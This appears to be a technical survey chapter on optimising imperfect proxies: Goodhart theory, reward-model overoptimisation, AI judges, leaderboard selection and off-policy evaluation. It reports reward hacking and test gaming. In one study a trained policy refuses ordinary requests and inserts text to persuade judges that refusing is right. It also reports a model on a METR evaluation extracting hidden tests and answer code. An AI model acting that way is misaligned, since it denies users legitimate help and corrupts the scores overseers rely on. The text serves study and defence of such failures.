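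Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the feasible set, then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true value rises until the policy reaches the face. After each later change of direction, the true value may fall.

A two-dimensional example has policies at points (x, y), where neither number is negative and 2x + y is at most 4. The true reward is x + y, but the proxy counts only x, so the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Training starts at (0.5, 2) and moves the policy straight to the boundary at (1, 2), which raises the true reward from 2.5 to 3. To increase x further, the policy has to move along the boundary to (2, 0). This doubles the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2. The fall occurs without any sampling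 error, which caused the late fall in the earlier example of training by small steps.

Karwowski and colleagues use the same picture to decide when to stop training. If the angle is known to be at most θ, it should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second. The threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71, so training stops at the corner, where the true value is 3.

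They tested the theory on small grid worlds, randomly generated problems and tree-shaped problems. The proxies blended the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true value rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That frequency depends on how they built the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often a reward written by hospital researchers would fail.

Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle θ might begin to fall. The guarantee fails if θ is set too low. To estimate the angle, researchers need some direct evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgements.

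### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

When selection is strong, the true value of the selected options depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. In one of their models, selection keeps only the options whose score exceeds a threshold t.

A policy worth v passes only if its error is larger than t − v. Selection therefore favours a policy worth 1 over a policy worth 0 by the ratio

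Pr(X > t − 1) / Pr(X > t)

The table gives this ratio for a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, for an exponential error, where Pr(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, and for a power-law error, where Pr(X > x) = 1/x³.

| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.03 |

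If the error is normally distributed, a small difference in true value becomes decisive as the threshold rises, because slightly larger errors are far rarer. If the error instead follows a power law, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so an extra unit of true value barely changes a candidate's chance of passing the threshold.

Now suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the normal error, the average true value of the policies that pass is about t/2, which grows without limit. The exponential error multiplies the density of each v by eᵛ, which moves the mean of the normal distribution to 1, so the average levels off there however high the threshold. For the power-law error and large t,

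Pr(X > t − v) ≈ Pr(X > t) · (1 + 3v/t)

Averaging v with these weights gives about 3/t. Selecting more strictly, by raising the threshold t from 10 to 100, therefore lowers the average value of the surviving policies from about 0.3 to about 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues prove, under general conditions, that the effect of strong selection for high scores depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that, as t grows, the probability of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability of an error above t. If the true values also have a finite mean and no upper limit, their average grows without limit as selection strengthens. Normal errors meet the condition on errors, but exponential ones do not. If the error is heavy-tailed and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the average true value returns to what it was without selection. A very high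 score then almost always comes from one enormous error, which is about as likely for a poor policy as for a good one.

A penalty for departing from the starting policy may not prevent this. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the new policy and under the starting one. Suppose the starting policy's scores follow the power law above, so that one outcome in a trillion scores over 10,000. A new policy that produces such outcomes one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If those high scores are all error, the true value hardly changes.

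Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models whose scores seemed to be light-tailed, although they could not search every possible text. If the errors were also independent of the true value, their theorem would predict that true quality keeps improving with more training. Other experiments had found that true quality declined under heavy training, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value.

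Errors in off-policy estimates are also unlikely to be independent of true value, and some may have heavy tails. IS weights for long hospital stays are products of many ratios, so their distribution is often close to lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. WIS estimates are bounded, so their errors are too, but this gives little protection if the error depends on the policy, as it did for the policy that left the sickest patients untreated.

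### When error depends on true value

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors depend on the true values. True values again follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores are exact for policies worth more than 1 or less than −1, while the mediocre policies in between have normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre policies, because only their scores can exceed their true values. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average true value at 0. By the ratio above it should be 1, since the best of the mediocre policies need the smallest errors to reach a given high score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops finding better policies.

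El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a *weak* law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a *strong* law, where it does harm. Like Kwa and colleagues, they found that the tail of the error decides the outcome, and they also assumed independence. In their 2025 paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. If the true goal and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true goal among options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about

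m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume the goal varies more than the error, so a is greater than b and the fraction is always positive. The goal then keeps improving, even though its correlation with the proxy within the selected group falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. A researcher who saw only the falling correlation might wrongly conclude that selection had stopped working.

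If a does not exceed b, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra unit of the proxy lowers the true goal by a quarter of a unit. An off-policy estimate could behave like this if its errors vary more than the policies' true values and it tends to overrate the worse policies.

The second case combines a light-tailed goal with a power-law error, linked so that large errors occur with low true values. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, whereas with independent errors a heavier tail does more damage, so the tail alone is not enough to predict the result.

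### When optimising an imperfect proxy helps

These results show what can go wrong under strong optimisation, but optimising an imperfect proxy often improves the true value too. In about four fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true value never dropped. The policy selected from the 1,000 was much better than a random one, and even with the power-law error, moderate selection favours better policies.

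In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how far a policy can safely move from a *base policy*, such as current practice. They require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Avoiding this is less demanding than requiring that the proxy never reverse the ranking of any two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less demanding standard to prove that, under its assumptions, optimising its repaired proxy never gives a worse result than the reference policy.

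Measure the true and proxy rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy reward then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Here χ² is the average, under the new policy, of the ratio between the new and old frequencies of each situation and action, minus 1. Therefore

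true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

For a single decision, that ratio of frequencies is the importance weight. When the number of records n is large, the effective sample size is about n / (1 + χ²), so a large χ² distance makes the new policy hard to score from old data as well as making a flawed reward dangerous. If the new policy takes an action that the base policy never takes, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

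In the running example, where the new policy swaps the doctors' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, χ² is 2.25. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. The lower bound falls to −0.6 if the correlation is 0.5, so the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on χ² in settings where maximising the proxy alone was known to fail. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the unrestricted policy raised it by using self-driving cars to block the entrances to a motorway so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely. In the blood glucose simulation, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. The table shows the *true* reward for four tasks, where higher is better.

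| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without the penalty, policies trained on the proxy did much worse than the base policy on every task. With it, they achieved more than 80 percent of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood glucose tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political consequences of some decisions. On the tomato task, the policy trained with the penalty beat the one trained on the true reward, presumably because training on the true reward had not found the best policy.

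The comparison makes the penalty look somewhat better than it would in practice. For each task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which researchers with only the proxy could not do. The theorem suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but estimating r requires at least some measurements of the true reward.

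## Reward models, AI judges and benchmarks as both target and score

A language model is also a policy: the situation is a user's prompt, and the action is the answer. No formula gives the quality of an answer, so developers usually learn a reward from people's choices, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. A starting model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair.
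2. Developers train a *reward model*, written r̂, which gives each answer a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r̂(y′) − r̂(y))). Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the average score.

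*Best-of-n sampling* replaces the third step with a simple search. The starting model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities in step 2 unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. Researchers report how far the average score rises above the starting model's average.

### Why the reward model cannot confirm the gain

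The comparisons correspond to the hospital's old records, and the reward model is a value function fitted to them. A developer can run the new policy as often as needed, so the average score has almost no sampling error, as with a policy tested in a simulator. If r is the score people would give on the same scale, the inflation is the average of r̂ − r over the new policy's answers. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the inflation, because the same reward model scores those answers too.

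Suppose the quality of the answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the winning score is then error on average, as it was for the 1,000 policies with unlimited records. Choosing the best of 16 answers raises the reward model's score by an average of 2.5 on any set of prompts, while people who rated the chosen answers would find a gain of 1.25.

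A second reward model trained on new labels would still repeat any habit of the labellers, such as a liking for long answers.

### An experiment with a gold standard

Measuring this gap with people takes a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which served as the "gold" standard. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

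As optimisation proceeded, the proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from the starting one by the square root of the KL divergence,

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

For best-of-n sampling, this distance depends only on n. Let u be the share of all possible answers to a prompt that have a lower proxy score than the chosen one. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the importance weight of the chosen answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that weight, and ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, so

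KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (natural-log units) and d = 1.355. The chosen answer's weight is at most 16, and its geometric average is e^1.835, or about 6.3.

The gold reward R, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

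Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation slows and then reverses that rise. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is half of what the initial slope alone would give. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

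| n | KL, in nats | d, also the gain at the initial slope | Gold gain on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, the gold gain peaks at about n = 1,400. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 raises the gain by a quarter, and going on to 60,000 reverses part of that increase.

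Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to points already collected. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small changes, since its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the curves predict the gold reward better than the inflation in those scores.

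### Larger proxies, more labels and a KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a later, gentler decline. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy size with the same α, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A developer who has fitted these trends can estimate the peak gold score for a proxy of another size.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, each increase in data also improved the gold score. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Making four passes through the same comparisons instead of one did not improve the gold score, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons improved it considerably.

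Gao and colleagues compared language models of only two sizes as the policy. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

KL divergence can serve as a warning when comparing runs of one method, but not when comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and for the same damage. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and it can also exploit the reward with only a small move. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead.

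Developers often include the divergence in the training target, which then becomes

average r̂ − λ · KL(π ‖ π_init)

The policy that maximises this gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r̂/λ). A larger λ weakens the effect of correct and wrong scores equally.

That may explain what happened when Gao and colleagues varied λ in reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap. The penalty also made the policy stop earlier, which a developer could do by ending the run. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Even a working limit on divergence gives little protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as in the earlier power-law example.

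### What the gold standard leaves out

The gold score comes from a model rather than a person. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of the experiment, because people's labels can also differ from what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. The experiment measures the effect of a proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, and a real project also has the labellers' mistakes.

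The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, and the measured gap between them is too small. A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence that the policy got worse than a rising one is that it improved.

Later work has found similar patterns with other models and methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same kind of decline at high KL divergence. Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the error, because the policy still fits a limited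 set of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the result depends on M, the number of comparisons, a relationship that the 2022 experiment had left without a clean formula. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached at any n.

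This peak gain closely followed a + b√(ln M), where a and b are constants. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for one based on ln M and 80.3 percent for one based on √M. The results for this proxy therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but they don't settle the exact formula. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). Multiplying M by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern held with somewhat more scatter when random noise changed a third of the labels.

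Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gold gain in a simplified model, where the rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the probability that any given answer is a suitable response to a new prompt. With n = 16 and K = 1.835, the first limit is 1.92σ, and a search by true reward would get 1.77σ. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. The proof uses the same argument that bounded the largest of many chance errors by √(2 ln K), where K was the number of candidates.

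The theorem sets an upper limit but doesn't predict a decline. To show how to approach that limit, the proof uses as its proxy an answer's expected gold reward given all the comparison data. This proxy has exactly the right amount of shrinkage, so every policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward, and searching harder causes no inflation. A reward model trained in the usual way has no such guarantee, and the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured show how far a fitted network can be from this ideal.

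In practice, a developer can't use either experiment to decide when to stop, because they have no gold model. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences and trained no policies. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left the rest to future work.

### A judge and its teacher

A general language model can also act as the judge by grading answers. *Reasoning judges* write out an analysis before giving a grade. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a judge supplies the reward and a related judge scores the result.

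Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They used its grades to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without. They also trained most of the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written analyses. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts, once with the judge used in training and once with the gold judge.

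The table shows the outcome for several judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the small judge and the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 means they always gave the same grade.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Score from training judge | Score from gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Near the maximum | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | High | Low by the end |
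| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's analyses | 86.0 | High | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, with the gold judge's analyses | 85.9 | Near the maximum | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with the gold judge's analyses | 89.3 | Near the maximum | High |

The first three judges reproduced the 2022 result. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the top grade of 9 on unseen prompts, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it. Agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict the outcome. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it failed and those trained with the 4B judge seemed to succeed.

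When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. For example, when asked which habits a person should change to become successful, the policy refused to write anything on the subject. The same strategy appeared throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. The two score columns alone would suggest that reasoning judges solve the problem.

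The gold judge gave these answers high grades, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. Its errors were correlated with the training judge's, because the training judge had learned to grade by copying the gold judge's analyses. When the training judge learned without those analyses, policies found tricks that worked only on the training judge.

The Llama policy also fooled an unrelated judge. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, so the judge, the prompts and the form of grading all differed from those in training. The policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and just below o3 (92.4), both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1 percent on the harder prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2 on them. The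 other two language models didn't reach such scores on Arena-Hard, so this transfer to a new judge is a risk but doesn't always happen.

Liu and colleagues had no panel of human raters, so they have no measure of the policy's true quality. Reading an answer that refuses a harmless request is enough to show that it is poor, but it would be much harder to tell this way whether a judge's grades for a competent essay were a little too generous.

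Grading by *rubric*, a list of separate criteria for each prompt, makes the judge's task narrower. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a policy gains from the judge's mistakes. A panel of stronger judges grades the finished answers using the same prompts, criteria and weights as in training, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the judges. Panel members matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. The method can't detect faults in the criteria, because both scores use them.

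*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the scores of the training judge with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. It treats a growing gap as a warning sign because a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve by a constant and couldn't make the curves diverge. This reasoning holds if a judge is equally generous to all answers. But curves that stay together don't rule out a problem, because both judges can overrate the same answers, as the training judge and gold judge did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

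### Choosing the best of many leaderboard entries

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers and journalists have treated the resulting leaderboard as a ranking of the best AI systems.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Publishing the highest of many noisy scores produces the optimizer's curse, even if no company trains on the votes.

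To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two intervals, each about 21 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company can benefit from this noise if it can discard the lower score.

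The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' summary of findings gives a simulated advantage of about 100 points from 10 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

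If the intervals for the two copies are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 *identical* variants would then score about 22 points too high on average, according to the earlier table of inflation by number of candidates. LMArena's 11 points for 50 variants would correspond to a standard error of about 5. Both standard errors are plausible for different numbers of votes. An advantage of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, and choosing the best of those is partly an improvement, as LMArena says.

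LMArena adds that the inflation fades because voting continues after release. That is right, but it fades more slowly if the old votes still count. If a variant was chosen on 3,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, a score that weights all 5,000 equally keeps 60 percent of the error. If more than ten variants had been tested in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further and permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

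Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena denies that it favoured large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Picking the best score from several variants biases that score upward, whether or not every developer knew about the option.

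The second problem that Singh and colleagues raise is that companies can train on what Arena users ask, which more votes don't fix. Every contest gives the companies involved another prompt, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 percent, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the same training would raise a score from human voters.

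### Training on the test task

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark without using the benchmark's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training, such as including many multiple-choice questions in the training data. They distinguish this from leaking the test questions, and they don't consider it misconduct.

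Practice with a test's type of question makes comparisons between models misleading. Suppose an older model answers 50 percent of a test's questions correctly and a newer one 60 percent, but both reach 62 percent after the same practice with questions of that type. The original ten-point lead came from preparation. Held-out questions in the same format would have shown the same lead, so they can't reveal the problem.

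Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for this by giving every model the same training on task-relevant data before testing it. After this adjustment, old and new models followed the same trend on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without it, newer models had appeared to make better use of a given amount of computing. Accuracy on MMLU also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, and reported cases of *emergence*, where an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, largely vanished.

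The correction makes all the models' scores comparable. But those scores still come from well-prepared models, so they don't measure how useful any of the models would be on work that looks nothing like the test.

### One test, three results

A model can also raise its score during the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

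On some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task instead of solving it. In one case it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

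| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. All three figures depend on METR having found the cheating.

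METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, and says the wording of the prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats. The results are evidence that a model gamed a score during a test, but not that OpenAI used the suite as a training target, which METR doesn't claim. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, for its view that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks.

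## Ways to separate the training target from the score

A trained policy's score can be too high because of sampling error, because training favours policies that the estimate overrates, or because the training target and the final score share a bias. These problems need different remedies.

### A test set used once

Sampling error doesn't inflate the score on average if researchers keep a test set out of training and don't use it to choose between policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) considers a test that wrongly passes a bad policy at most 5 percent of the time. If researchers test two candidates and adopt one that passes, their chance of adopting a bad policy can reach 10 percent. With twenty candidates, it can reach 100 percent, so the test no longer guarantees anything. The test also loses its guarantee if researchers adjust a policy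 that failed and test the new version on the same records.

A test set leaves fewer records for training, which is a serious cost when there are few patients.

### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* uses every record for both fitting and scoring. Researchers divide the records into, say, five equal folds, fit a model on four of them and calculate the score on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored every fold, then average the five scores. The average measures different things depending on what they refit each time.

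When researchers split the records into five folds, they may refit only the auxiliary models, such as the value function q̂ or the model of the doctors' probabilities, and leave the policy unchanged. This estimates that policy's value, but the policy was trained on all the records, including those in the scoring fold. If they retrain the policy too, they get five policies, each scored on records that weren't used to train it. The average score then estimates the value of the *training procedure* when it has four fifths of the data, not the value of the single policy that a hospital would train on all its records and use.

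*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares the two approaches for policies that can treat only a fixed share of people. Such a policy ranks people by how much treatment seems likely to help them and treats those at the top. Li trained each policy on the same records later used to score it, and measured the error of the doubly robust (DR) estimate on data where the true value was known.

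| Data | Average error of ordinary DR | After refitting only the outcome model | After retraining the policy on each fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated | 0.181 | 36% larger | 92% smaller |
| IHDP, a standard dataset with simulated outcomes | 0.242 | 18% larger | 69% smaller |
| Six other sets of simulated outcomes for the IHDP cases | 0.137 to 0.891 | 16 to 27% larger | 58 to 82% smaller |

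Refitting only the outcome model made the overestimate worse every time. To see how this can happen, suppose the policy chooses a treatment that the doctors gave a patient with probability 0.5. The patient's expected reward under that treatment is 0.7, but by luck the recorded reward is 1. An outcome model whose training data include this patient might predict 0.85, and the patient would then add 0.85 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.15 to the DR sum. A model refitted to other patients predicts 0.7, so the patient adds 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3. The contribution rises because overfitting had moved the first prediction toward the lucky reward, which made the correction term smaller.

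For a policy fixed in advance, errors from unlucky patients would cancel this one. But training favours the treatments that lucky patients received, so the errors no longer cancel.

The last column of the table compares each estimate with its intended target, the true value of the retrained policies. Measured against the original policy's true value instead, the error still fell by 89 percent on the fully simulated data and 69 percent on IHDP, so the change of target added little error there. The evidence is narrow because seven of the eight tests used the same IHDP cases. On three datasets from randomised trials, ordinary DR showed no average overestimate to remove. Li advises researchers to decide whether to retrain on each fold based on where the policy came from, rather than by trying to detect the bias. A policy trained on separate records doesn't need this retraining.

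Refitting an auxiliary model can still make the estimate for a *fixed* policy more accurate. *Mitigating double-dipping in behavior-agnostic RL* (Aslan, Bongers and Oliehoek) studies DICE estimators, which learn how much more often each situation and action would occur under the new policy than in the records. These estimators usually learn the ratios and calculate the score from the same data. The paper's version, SplitDICE, learns the ratios on some folds of the data and calculates the score on another.

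In a small grid game called FrozenLake, five-fold SplitDICE reduced the mean squared error by about two thirds over 20 simulated datasets. Only the comparison between five folds and no splitting was significant, and only at the 10 percent level (adjusted p = 0.062). The published figures are also inconsistent, because the mean squared errors should be at least as large as the variances, but the variances are thousands of times larger. These results therefore offer weak support for refitting, and they aren't evidence about the optimizer's curse, since the policy was never trained on the records used to score it.

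### Training on a lower bound

A test set can reveal that training chose a bad policy, but it doesn't help training choose a better one. *Pessimism* does this by training on a lower bound of the estimated value. Let U(π) be a limit on the estimation error that holds, with high probability, for every policy at once. Training then maximises

V̂(π) − α · U(π)

where α runs from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (the full lower bound). The variance penalty described earlier is one version of this idea. When a policy makes several decisions, the penalty applies at each step.

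Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. If the estimate for one good policy is too low, training can still choose another good policy. If the estimate for one bad policy is far too high, training may choose that policy. In the notation used here, with π° as the best policy, the loss from choosing the wrong policy is at most

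min over π of [V(π°) − V(π) + (1 + α) · U(π)] + (1 − α) · max over π of U(π)

Without pessimism, the last term is the uncertainty about the *least* known policy, which is usually enormous. With α = 1 it disappears, and a small loss requires only one good policy that the records cover well. The proof for α = 1 takes one line. For the chosen policy π* and any other policy π,

V(π*) ≥ V̂(π*) − U(π*) ≥ V̂(π) − U(π) ≥ V(π) − 2U(π)

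Suppose the doctors' policy saves 70 percent of patients and the estimate of that figure can be wrong by at most 1 point, while estimates for some distant policies can be wrong by 10. Training on the estimate itself could produce a policy up to 11 points worse than the doctors', while training on the lower bound could produce one at most 2 points worse.

Pessimistic training can reject the best policy when that policy is far from the data. If a distant policy would save 76 percent of patients and its estimate is exactly right, its lower bound is still only 66. The lower bound for the doctors' policy is 69, so pessimistic training keeps the doctors' policy and gives up six points. Four times as many records might halve both uncertainties, and the distant policy would then have the higher lower bound, 71 compared with 69.5. But if the doctors never gave the treatments the distant policy uses,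 more records from them won't help.

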